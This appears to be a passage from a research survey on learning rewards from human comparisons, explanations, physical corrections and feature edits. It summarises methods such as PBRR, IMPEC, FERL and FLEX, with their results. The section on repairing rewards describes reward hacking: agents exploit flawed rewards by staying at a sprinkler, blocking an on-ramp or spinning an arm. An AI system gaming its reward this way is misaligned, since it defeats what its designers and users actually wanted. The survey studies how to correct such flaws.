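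Suppose the true weight on the laptop is 0.6. Under the belief from the demonstrations, a weight of 0.05 starts out 44 times as likely as 0.6. If β = 5 and two trajectories differ by one unit in distance to the laptop, each time the person chooses the farther one, 0.6 becomes 1.7 times as likely relative to 0.05. The learner would need eight such answers in a row for 0.6 to become the more likely of the two, compared with one under the flat prior.

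The program then chooses each pair of trajectories by information gain. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the laptop, the program tends, without a separate rule, to choose pairs whose trajectories differ in their distance from the laptop.

### A sentence to go with each comparison

A well-chosen pair of trajectories can still confuse the person comparing them. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question might pair a low trajectory that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. A person would reasonably conclude that the robot is still unsure about stacking.

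Habibian and colleagues solve this by choosing pairs that also reveal what the robot has learned. In the dishes example, both trajectories would end with the dishes stacked, and only the height along the way would differ. Their robots learned as quickly as ones that asked questions chosen only to be informative, and people could also tell what the robots had learned.

In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot tells the person in words, before the comparisons, which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it. Xing's analysis suggests why this could help even when the pairs are already well chosen. Choosing better questions can't make up for inattention that it doesn't reduce. The minimum number of answers needed to find out which option is better grows with the square of the inattention, so if β falls by half when attention is already low, a learner needs about four times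 as many answers.

After an explanation, the learner also interprets the answers as if the person saw only the named feature. It keeps β at its usual value for that feature and sets it to zero for all the others.

### Gains with few questions

Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features, and the simulated teachers neglected one or two of them, for 20 cases in all.

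On average over these cases, the informed prior raised normalized reward over the standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in the case where the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding the misleading belief about the neglected ones.

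The prior can also discard good information. When the variance test wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, the learner reset the weight it had learned from the demonstrations to zero and had to relearn it through questions. As a result, it initially performed worse than a version with the correct diagnosis.

The researchers also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the original demonstrations had neglected the cat, after ten questions the standard method still brought the knife closer to the cat than the informed prior did. When they had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods produced similar movements, probably because the available trajectories varied so much in direction that useful comparisons were easy to find.

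Explanations were less successful in the simulations. With the informed prior, they made little difference when teachers had neglected two features. When teachers had neglected one, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. With the standard prior, explanations led to a lower reward than comparisons alone.

This is because the simulated users considered every feature according to its true weight when they received no explanation, but considered only the features named in the explanation when they received one. An explanation could therefore only remove information, including any evidence about how to balance the laptop against the cup.

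For example, a user who considers only the laptop gives similar answers whether its weight is 0.6 or 0.9. With β = 5 and a difference of one unit, they choose the trajectory farther from the laptop 95 percent of the time at a weight of 0.6 and 99 percent at 0.9. But because the squared weights can sum to at most 1, a laptop weight of 0.9 leaves at most 0.44 for the cup, whose true weight in this example is 0.7. The learner could therefore protect the laptop at the expense of the coffee.

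### Eighty questions per person

Real people can't weigh everything at once, so explanations might help them more, as they did in a study where 12 people compared ways for a robot to carry a mug of coffee. Each person answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks under each of four conditions, using either the standard or the informed prior, with or without an explanation. Participants watched simulated trajectories side by side because some would have been unsafe on a real robot arm.

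Merker and colleagues tested six hypotheses. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations improve the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations make questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
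| Explanations make the purpose of questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| Explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
| People prefer to have explanations | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

The prior and the explanations both had large effects on the reward, as measured by partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.92 for the prior and 0.87 for explanations. These values are high partly because everyone began with the same simulated demonstrations and the same correct diagnosis, which left little else to vary. They reflect an improvement that was consistent across people, but they don't measure how much better the robot would behave.

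The two changes helped about equally on their own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also reduced workload from about 25 to 17 on the 100-point scale, unlike in the ASQ study.

Naming a feature also changed which pairs the program chose, because a program that assumes people ignore the other features learns nothing from pairs that differ only in those. Merker and colleagues did not separate the effects of choosing different pairs and interpreting the answers differently from the effect of people's improved attention.

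The assumption that people ignore everything else could also cause errors. Suppose one trajectory stays one unit farther from the laptop, while the other keeps the cup one unit more upright. The program may well choose this pair, because it assumes the cup has no effect on the answer. A person who considers both features, with weights of 0.7 for the cup and 0.6 for the laptop, will choose the upright cup 62 percent of the time at β = 5. The learner would take that choice as evidence that the person doesn't mind being close to the laptop. A single answer would multiply the odds of a laptop weight of 0, relative to the true weight of 0.6, by ten.

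Some participants found it hard to set the other features aside. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing all of them. Merker and colleagues propose widening the request to include more features as the robot becomes more certain, so that later answers can also show how the features compare. They have not yet tested when to do this, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

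They also compared the workload of their explained comparisons with the workload of the explained demonstrations in the ASQ study, which had different participants. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not significant. Excluding physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing between trajectories doesn't require people to move the arm, but there was no clear reduction in mental effort.

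## Correcting rewards without explanations

Explanations take effort to give, and a wrong one can do more harm than none. Wu found that people can write plausible reasons for choices they never made. Language models can also misread the reasons people give. Plain feedback may be enough if the learner uses it well. Nayak and colleagues found that reasons no longer improved the judges' ratings once the learner used regularization.

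Several methods therefore correct rewards without using explanations, for example by changing the reward the learner starts from, the trajectories people compare or the things people can move.

### Repairing the designer's reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). Like ITERS, it keeps the reward the designer wrote and adds a learned correction, g:

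repaired reward = designer's reward + g

The correction is a neural network that takes a single step of behavior (a state, an action and the next state) and outputs a number. PBRR also needs a *reference policy*, an existing way of doing the task that doesn't have to be good. Each round has three steps.

1. The agent trains on the current repaired reward.
2. The program collects k trajectories from the agent and k from the reference policy. A person compares each of the agent's trajectories with each of the reference's, which makes k² comparisons.
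3. The program trains g again from the beginning on all the comparisons so far.

A comparison only requires the better trajectory to score higher, so the learner could either raise its reward or lower the other one's. PBRR prefers to lower rewards, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high somewhere. Its loss has three terms:

loss = comparison loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)²

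The first average covers pairs of trajectories A and B that the designer's reward ranks correctly, and it keeps g near zero on both. The second covers pairs that the designer's reward ranks wrongly, and it keeps g near zero only on the preferred trajectory. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so g can eventually also raise rewards if fitting the comparisons requires it.

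### The weaving car again

The designer's reward gives the steady drive 1.0 and the weaving drive 1.6, while the passenger's true rewards are 1.0 and 0.4. The passenger chooses the steady drive. The table shows three corrections that reproduce the true difference of 0.6, so all three have the same comparison loss.

| | g(steady) | g(weaving) | Repaired rewards | g(preferred)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
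| Raise the steady drive | 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 and 1.6 | 1.44 |
| Change both | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 and 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Lower the weaving drive | 0 | −1.2 | 1.0 and 0.4 | 0 |

PBRR favors the last one, which restores the passenger's rewards exactly. Spread over four lane changes, the correction is −0.3 for each.

However, g could also produce the −1.2 by penalizing speeds above 25 meters per second. The car would then earn the most reward by driving at 25, with no incentive to weave. If the reference policy is the steady drive, the next round would compare two nearly identical drives, and learning would stall. The passenger would never get the drive they like better, at 28 meters per second in a single lane.

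The paper gives a similar example of a repair that stops too early. It proves that, under assumptions that include error-free answers, the agent does at least as well as the reference policy once its behavior stops changing. The car in the example meets that guarantee but still has the wrong reward.

A reference policy that sometimes drives at 28 in one lane would solve the problem. The passenger would prefer that drive to the steady one, and the designer's reward also ranks it higher, at 1.6 versus 1.0. The loss would then pull g toward zero on the fast drive, which would leave lane changes to be penalized. In further tests, a randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as the usual ones. The researchers conclude that the range of behavior a reference policy covers matters more than its quality.

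Because g receives one step at a time, it can penalize every lane change but can't penalize only the third within five steps. It would match the preferences of the passenger in the table better than those of the simulated user of Gajcin and colleagues, who tolerated two lane changes in that span.

### Hundreds or thousands of comparisons per round

The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks from the work of Pan and colleagues.

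| Task | Flaw in the designer's reward | What the agent does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Merging traffic | Counts average speed, not commuting time | Blocks the on-ramp | 361 |
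| Watering tomatoes | Rewards visits to a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

The alternatives included learning a whole reward from comparisons, learning a correction without the two penalties, and keeping the agent's behavior close to the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR did much better than all of them in every task except traffic, where learning a whole reward did equally well. Two rounds used 722 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. Over nine random seeds, no alternative did significantly better than PBRR in any task after the first round.

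The tomato task shows why the initial reward matters. A learner without the designer's reward saw many pairs in which the agent that visited more tomatoes was better. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward it had learned was for being on a tomato's square, so the agent stayed on one square. The designer's reward already counted only the first visit to each tomato, so PBRR only had to remove the reward at the sprinkler. With a random network in place of the designer's reward, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance.

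The two penalties also mattered, because the reference policy watered only three of the tomatoes. Without the penalties, the learner raised the reward along that policy's route, so the agent never explored the rest of the garden.

A program supplied all the answers, and the researchers say that collecting so many from experts would cost too much. At ten seconds each, 361 comparisons would take an hour and 6,241 would take more than 17 hours. The program's answers were fairly reliable. In the tomato task, PBRR did worse when the researchers doubled the noise. With doubled noise, an answer that had a 90 percent chance of being correct has a 75 percent chance.

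### Guessing what a push was meant to change

A physical correction contains more detail than a choice between two trajectories, but much of that detail is accidental. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) presents a paper in which Andrea Bajcsy, Anca Dragan and two colleagues address this problem by updating one feature at a time.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* gives the details. When someone pushes a robot arm, the program bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push and treats the result as what the person wanted. The ordinary update then changes the weight of every feature:

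new weight = old weight + α × (feature in the bent trajectory − feature in the planned one)

where α sets the size of the update. The one-at-a-time version applies this formula only to the feature that changed most, after putting all features on comparable scales.

Suppose the car plans the weaving drive and the passenger holds the steering wheel to keep it in its lane. The share of steps with a lane change falls from 0.8 to 0, and the average speed feature falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because the car is stuck behind a slower vehicle. With α = 0.5, the ordinary update lowers the weight on lane changes from 0 to −0.4 and the weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.25. The one-at-a-time update changes only the lane-change weight, which is right because the passenger never objected to the speed.

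The rule in effect infers the person's reason from the size of each change, and the inference can be wrong. If the car had planned only two lane changes and the vehicle ahead had been driving at 22 meters per second, the lane feature would fall by 0.4 and the speed feature by 0.6. The learner would cut the weight on speed to 0.1 and still put no penalty on changing lanes.

A simulated person wanted a robot to carry coffee closer to the table but tended to pull the cup toward their own body as well. On average, they had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps with the ordinary update and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time version. When their pushes were exact, the two versions behaved identically.

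In a study by the same researchers, ten people corrected a real robot arm that either learned from their pushes or returned to its original plan. People spent less effort and time on corrections when the arm learned. However, each task had only one unknown weight, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify which feature a person meant to correct.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that several corrections can reveal more together than separately. For example, a passenger who holds the car in its lane and then accelerates once the road is clear gives good evidence that speed wasn't the problem.

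Moments when people don't intervene are harder to interpret. Learning algorithms usually assume that a person steps in only when the robot departs significantly from what that person wants. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) tested this kind of assumption with 60 people who supervised a robot as it moved objects. The participants were more sensitive to poor behavior from a highly competent robot, so a lack of intervention can mean different things with different robots.

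### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) removes some of the guesswork in interpreting corrections by having the person move objects instead of the robot. When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves relative to the table's edge and every other object, and its path gets longer, so the reason for the correction is ambiguous. In an *environment edit*, the person moves the laptop until the robot's motion is acceptable. The motion itself stays fixed, so only the moved object can explain the edit.

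Their method, FERRET, learns a feature from a series of such states, ordered from bad to acceptable. Its simplest version describes each object by its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop 20 centimeters to the left therefore has the same effect on the input as moving the hand 20 centimeters to the right, and one network can learn from both kinds of correction. Two other versions infer the relations between objects.

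In the most relevant test, a cup stood beside the laptop, although the robot only had to avoid the laptop. When the researchers moved the robot, every version learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When they moved the laptop away from the cup, the simplest version learned a feature close to the true one, even with the laptop in a new place. The other two also learned to avoid the laptop but kept too far away. An earlier method could not connect the feature to the laptop because it lacked the necessary information about objects.

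This is good but small-scale evidence that a well-chosen action can replace a stated reason. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and repeated each test with five random seeds. They plan a user study to see when people would choose to move the object rather than the robot.

An edit shows which object matters but not why. Someone who moves a laptop may want to protect electronics, fragile things or that particular laptop. Further edits could help, since people using FERRET's virtual scene can also change an object's properties, for instance by swapping a full cup for an empty one.

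Environment edits would be less useful for the weaving car. A passenger could replay the drive without the surrounding traffic, which would show whether close passes were the problem. But the edit keeps the car's own motion fixed, so it would not show whether the problem was speed or lane changes. Ngui and colleagues therefore present edits as a complement to physical corrections.

### Fifty thousand comparisons and a spinning arm

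The simplest alternative to asking for reasons is to collect more comparisons. Tien and colleagues tested this by training reward networks on up to 52,326 error-free comparisons, with every feature of the true reward available as an input. They then trained agents on the learned rewards in three tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

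| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward included a small bonus for it, and spinning raised that bonus far beyond anything in the data. The learned reward gave the spinning arm 45.0 and an arm trained on the true reward 3.4, even though the spinning arm did much worse on the true reward.

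Joint speed is a *distractor feature*, an input that has no effect on the true reward. Eight of the 13 inputs in this task were distractors. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors Tien and colleagues removed, and removing all eight improved it drastically. A person could have given the learner the same help by saying that only the distance to the target and the effort mattered.

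The feeding task is a weaker case for explanations. Nearly every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward reducing the spoon's position relative to the mouth, even past zero. The agent therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing distractors didn't help, because the network was misusing a relevant feature. A person asked for a reason might well have said "the spoon got closer to the mouth," which would not have corrected the error, although a comparison with a spoon behind the head would have corrected it.

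More comparisons raised the success rate for feeding from 5.7 percent with 780 comparisons to 43.7 percent with 7,140 and 60.3 percent with 52,326. Over the same range, the success rate rose by only 6 percentage points for reaching and 1.3 for scratching. In a fourth task, making a simulated cheetah run, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly ranked good running above poor running. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends mostly on forward speed.

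The data are also less varied than the number 52,326 suggests. That is the number of possible pairs among 324 trajectories, all from a trained agent that sometimes took random actions. If hardly any of the 324 put the spoon behind the head, comparing every pair can't show that doing so is bad. This also explains the plateau that Mahmud and colleagues found when they gave REVEALE more trajectories.

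In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues tried to fill such gaps with trajectories from the agent itself, but the agent still performed poorly. In each of 50 rounds, they collected ten new trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with the old ones and with each other, and continued training. If the agent spun its arm, the new comparisons should have included that behavior and ranked it lower, so this result is the strongest evidence against relying on comparisons alone.

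PBRR also collects comparisons of the agent's latest behavior, and it succeeded. But it started from a designer's reward that was largely right and retrained its correction from scratch each round, whereas Tien and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had already learned a misspecified reward. The tasks also differed, so the two papers don't show which differences mattered.

Labeling errors make large datasets even less useful. In one test by Tien and colleagues, a simulated user with β = 1 mislabeled fewer than 3 percent of the comparisons. Adding more comparisons from this user made the agent's behavior worse, though the share of errors barely changed.

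### Sorting trajectories

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* studies a harder case, in which the learner has a fixed collection of trajectories and cannot produce new ones. In three of its six simulated tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Agents in the data usually go straight to the goal and stop there, so the water is usually calm when they succeed. A learner that rewards calm water will produce an agent that stands still whether or not it has reached the goal.

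The proposed remedy, IMPEC, has people rank trajectories instead of judging unrelated pairs. It keeps a sorted list and chooses the next trajectory whose rank would be most informative about the reward. People compare that trajectory with ones already on the list to find its place, which implies how it compares with all the others. Sorting 30 trajectories by repeatedly halving the list takes at most 119 answers and yields 435 comparisons.

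The table shows the average true reward over five runs. Each method could use up to 300 comparisons in the easier tasks and 600 in the two harder ones (lava with a moving goal, and going to a door).

| Task | What accompanies the goal in training | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by information gain | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 |
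| Lava | Calm water | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 |
| Lava with a moving goal | The goal's usual position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 |
| Fetching a key | Yellow | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 |
| Going to a door | The upper wall | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

On average, IMPEC did better than random pairs in all six tasks, but the difference was clear only for lava with a moving goal (p = 0.01). In a larger test with 25 runs per method, learning failed twice with IMPEC and six times with random pairs, but this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.082).

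Random pairs also became reliable with enough data, but the learner needed 1,500 comparisons to give results as consistent as IMPEC's. The paper describes this as ten times IMPEC's data because it counts only the 150 random pairs IMPEC began with. IMPEC used another 150 comparisons for sorting, so it required one fifth as many human answers, not one tenth.

Choosing pairs by information gain without sorting them worked no better than choosing at random, with both methods failing six times in 25. This suggests that choosing better questions may not make up for a lack of explanations. The program could choose only from the trajectories it had, and at most a tenth of them were low-reward.

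Sorting could also reduce the number of answers PBRR needs. The 6,241 comparisons in one round of the pandemic task involve only 158 trajectories, and sorting those trajectories would take at most 1,009 answers. But sorting assumes that people answer consistently. One mistake can misplace a trajectory, and the program would then derive many wrong comparisons from its position. The researchers kept errors rare in their tests and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to them.

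### What equal time would show

The disagreement is about whether well-chosen examples can break the correlations that a person could point out by giving a reason. They can if someone can produce a trajectory in which one feature changes without the other, the program chooses that trajectory, and the person notices the difference. Moving the laptop away from the cup meets all three conditions. A fixed collection of drives on a crowded road fails the first, because the car can gain speed there only by weaving.

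A reason can help even when no such trajectory exists, but only if the learner already connects the words with the right feature. If it doesn't, learning from reasons also requires varied examples, as in ReCouPLe's tests, which always included a second task.

When both approaches are possible, the better one depends on how reliably people answer. In the earlier example of the distance passenger and the right-lane passenger, naming a feature gave about 0.2 bits of information, while a better pair of drives would give about 0.15 bits at β = 1.6 and 0.79 bits at β = 5.65. If the questions take equally long to answer, asking for a reason is slightly better at the lower β and much worse at the higher β.

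An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same amount of time instead of the same number of questions. Suppose each participant teaches a simulated car for 30 minutes. One group only compares drives, and the program can generate any pair it estimates to be informative. A second group also gives a reason for each choice. A third group instead answers an unrelated question of similar length after each choice, such as how confident they are, because pausing to think might itself improve the choices. If a comparison takes ten seconds and the extra question another ten, the first group would make 180 comparisons and the others 90.

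Half of each group would teach on crowded roads, where speed and weaving always occur together, and half on roads where the program can separate them. Everyone would then ride in the resulting cars on new roads and choose the one they preferred, without knowing which method had produced each car. If people preferred the cars taught with reasons only when the teaching took place on crowded roads, designers could ask for reasons only when better examples were unavailable. If people preferred those cars after teaching on either kind of road, the argument for relying on plain comparisons would be much weaker.

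Basu and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed instead, as did Holk and colleagues. Guan and colleagues gave both methods equal time in their Enduro test, and the one with explanations performed better, but the one without them did not select situations for how informative they were.

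## When the feature that matters is missing from the learner's description of the world

A reason or a well-chosen comparison helps only if the learner can represent the feature it points to. In the highway example, whether the learner can do so depends on what the passenger dislikes.

Suppose a passenger dislikes the left lane. Every state records the car's sideways position, but the reward doesn't depend on it. Almost any explanation can fix this, whether the passenger points to the position or says "stay out of the left lane." A learner that works directly from the state can then penalize positions in that lane, but one that only adjusts weights on a fixed list of features first needs a feature for position added to the list.

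Weaving is harder because it can't be seen in a single state. A program has to compare the car's position across several states and count the changes. Pointing to the sideways position narrows the search, but the learner still has to work out that it should count changes. A rule like the ones ITERS accepts supplies that calculation, and so can the sentence "it kept changing lanes" if a program can turn it into code.

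Now suppose the passenger objects because they feel sick. The simulator records nothing about the passenger, and the same drive might make them sick after lunch but not before. The learner has no input that corresponds to nausea, however clearly the passenger explains it. A designer could add one, such as a button for reporting nausea, or settle for a stand-in, such as how sharply the car moves sideways.

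### Noticing the gap

Most learners look for the weights that best explain a person's feedback, without checking whether any weights explain it well. Bobu and colleagues check this by estimating the rationality parameter β along with the weights. If the person seems to act at random whatever the weights are, the learner probably lacks a feature, as their robot arm lacked one for distance from the person's body.

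They tested this on demonstrations and physical corrections, but the idea is easiest to see with comparisons. Suppose the passenger chooses the steady drive over the weaving one, then chooses the drive at 28 meters per second in a single lane over the steady one. The table shows how probable this pair of answers is for a learner that represents only speed and for one that also represents lane changes. The weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1.

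| | Speed only (weight 1 or −1) | Speed and lane changes (weights 0.8 and −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 25% | 25% |
| β = 1 | 15% | 59% |
| β = 5 | 0.06% | 99.5% |

If speed is the learner's only feature, the best explanation is that the passenger answers at random (β = 0). Random answers carry no information about the weight on speed, so the learner should leave that weight unchanged. The first choice alone would not have revealed that a feature was missing, because a dislike of speed explains it.

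For physical corrections, the robot has to estimate β while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ × (|u|² − |u\*|²)]

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and the robot knows only the cup's height above the table. If the person pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with 0.5 to change the cup's height, they waste little effort, and β is 4. If they instead push sideways with 3 and down with 0.5, they could have lowered the cup just as much with far less effort, and β is 0.11.

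The robot then multiplies its usual update by the probability that a known feature explains the push. If that probability is 0.1, an accidental downward movement that would have changed the weight on height by 0.20 changes it by only 0.02.

In a study with 12 people, this approach reduced errors when participants corrected something the robot had no feature for, and did no significant harm when the robot had one. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes to the rest of the robot's behavior, but the robot still didn't learn what they wanted.

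The check can fail when behavior driven by the missing feature also fits a known one. Twelve other people guided a cup away from their own bodies, and some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop. From those paths, the learner inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

β can also be low when no feature is missing. When people showed the robot how to keep the cup near the table, most lowered it gradually, while the best path under the robot's feature lowered it immediately. Their demonstrations therefore looked noisy, although the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

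### Teaching a feature by moving away from it

Once the robot notices a gap, it can ask the person to fill it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that does this whenever β falls below a threshold. The person gives *feature traces*, movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems acceptable.

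A neural network φ learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. If P(s over s′) is the resulting probability that state s has the higher value, the training loss is

loss = −Σ log P(earlier over later) − ½ Σ log [P(s over s′) × P(s′ over s)]

The first sum covers every pair of states within a trace and makes the value fall along the trace. The second covers pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces, and is lowest when the two values in each pair are equal. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,500 training examples, including the pairs from the second sum.

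The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier correction it couldn't explain to set the weight.

In three tasks that each had one missing feature, this method, FERL, learned rewards closer to the true reward than a neural network trained on demonstrations did. The demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than the traces. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's. Rewards that used these features were also better than those learned from expert demonstrations, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

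The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the experiment didn't test whether people can identify the missing feature themselves. The researchers also, in effect, told the learner which inputs mattered, because they had to train each network on either positions or orientations to keep it from relying on coincidences.

Bobu and colleagues suspect that people would not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Weaving poses a different problem. Because φ evaluates one state at a time, a passenger could teach it to recognize weaving only if the state included recent lane changes. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach by having people teach every feature separately before they demonstrate the whole task, but φ would still need those lane changes in the state.

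Feature traces can't make up for missing inputs either. Ngui and colleagues, who build on feature traces in their work on moving objects, tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups because none of its inputs distinguished them. Two of the team's models, which received inputs showing whether the cup was open, learned with almost no error that the robot didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed.

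### An extra feature for each driver

A learner can also build a feature from ordinary comparisons, without anyone naming or demonstrating it. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four handwritten driving features: lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. They added a fifth, computed by a neural network, and trained the network together with the feature weights.

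Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of drives, with 70 comparisons used to train networks and 30 to choose among them. On 75 further comparisons, the extra feature improved predictions by between 2 and 21 percent for every driver except the one whose choices the handwritten features already predicted best. With the handwritten features alone, the best drives for nearly all the drivers were almost identical. With the extra feature, the best drives differed from driver to driver, but the drivers never judged whether they preferred them.

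The feature learned for one driver favored being to the left of the other car but did not distinguish between being ahead of it and behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars. When Katz and colleagues added an input showing whether the cars were moving apart or closing in, the feature favored being ahead. The network could not have learned this preference from more comparisons using the original inputs.

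The extra feature mixed speed, heading and distance, so a driver would struggle to approve or correct it. The program used only the handwritten features to choose the drives people compared, so the extra feature could also miss a concern that those features didn't suggest.

### Adding, broadening and removing features

Language can introduce a missing feature with a name that people understand. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method that shows GPT-4o a person's demonstration beside the robot's trajectory. The language model names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to calculate it. The learner then fits new weights and repeats the process if the robot's behavior is still wrong. In simulation, the program checked the behavior against the true features, which a real learner doesn't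 have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person should make that judgment instead.

ALGAE never removes a feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which edits the feature list after each natural-language correction. GPT-4o can *add* one feature, *generalize* existing ones (for instance, from laptops to all electronics), and *mask* those that don't matter. FLEX then learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

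FLEX could in principle handle weaving, because its feature code takes a whole trajectory as input and could count lane changes. But its prompts are mainly for getting distances to objects, so someone would have to broaden them. FLEX can also generalize only to properties in the scene description, which already labels the laptop and phone "electronic."

The main simulated test used sequences of five corrections, each starting from the features left by the previous one. In one sequence, a robot arm carried coffee.

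| Objects on the table | Person's correction | Appropriate edit |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add closeness to the bowl |
| Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add distance from the laptop |
| Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| Phone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalize from the laptop to electronics |

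The person is wrong about the bowl at the start, but the mistake causes trouble only when the laptop is next to the bowl. There is another error in the fourth scene, where the arm avoids the phone only because it is avoiding the laptop in the same place. Someone who judged the robot by its movements would see nothing to correct until the laptop was gone.

FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and continued to perform well. The alternatives needed more corrections and then got worse. ALGAE could not remove the bowl feature after adding it. Another method started with an exhaustive list of features and only removed them, so any feature it failed to remove could fit the demonstrations by coincidence. In a new scene, such a feature moves the arm toward or away from an object that doesn't matter.

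A simpler test on a grid shows which edits each method handles. The numbers are average normalized rewards, where 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 the worst.

| Edit needed | ALGAE (adds) | Exhaustive list (removes) | One request for a new list | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

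Asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list at once gave erratic results. Much of FLEX's advantage over that method therefore came from dividing the job into smaller questions. Its advantage over the other two methods is less surprising, because the researchers designed the tests to require edits that those methods can't make.

In the user study, 12 people typed five corrections for each of three methods on a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Between FLEX and the exhaustive list, only the difference in understanding intent was significant. FLEX's ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly from those of either method. When the researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

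Participants could replay the robot's movement and the correct movement as often as they liked. This made errors easier to spot than they would be at home, where nobody can show the user the correct movement in advance.

### When the designer misunderstands the agent

The person's beliefs about the world can also be wrong. A designer who believes that the car changes lanes only when its lane is blocked has no reason to penalize weaving. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that such mistaken beliefs are a common source of misspecified rewards.

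In their account, a person starts with expectations about which states the agent will visit or avoid. They choose a reward they believe will produce this behavior, given how they think the agent and its environment work. The reward is misspecified if, in the real environment, at least one policy that is best under it violates an expectation. The designer's reward for speed would meet their expectations in the world they imagine but not on the actual highway.

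Their algorithm works backward from the reward to the expectations.

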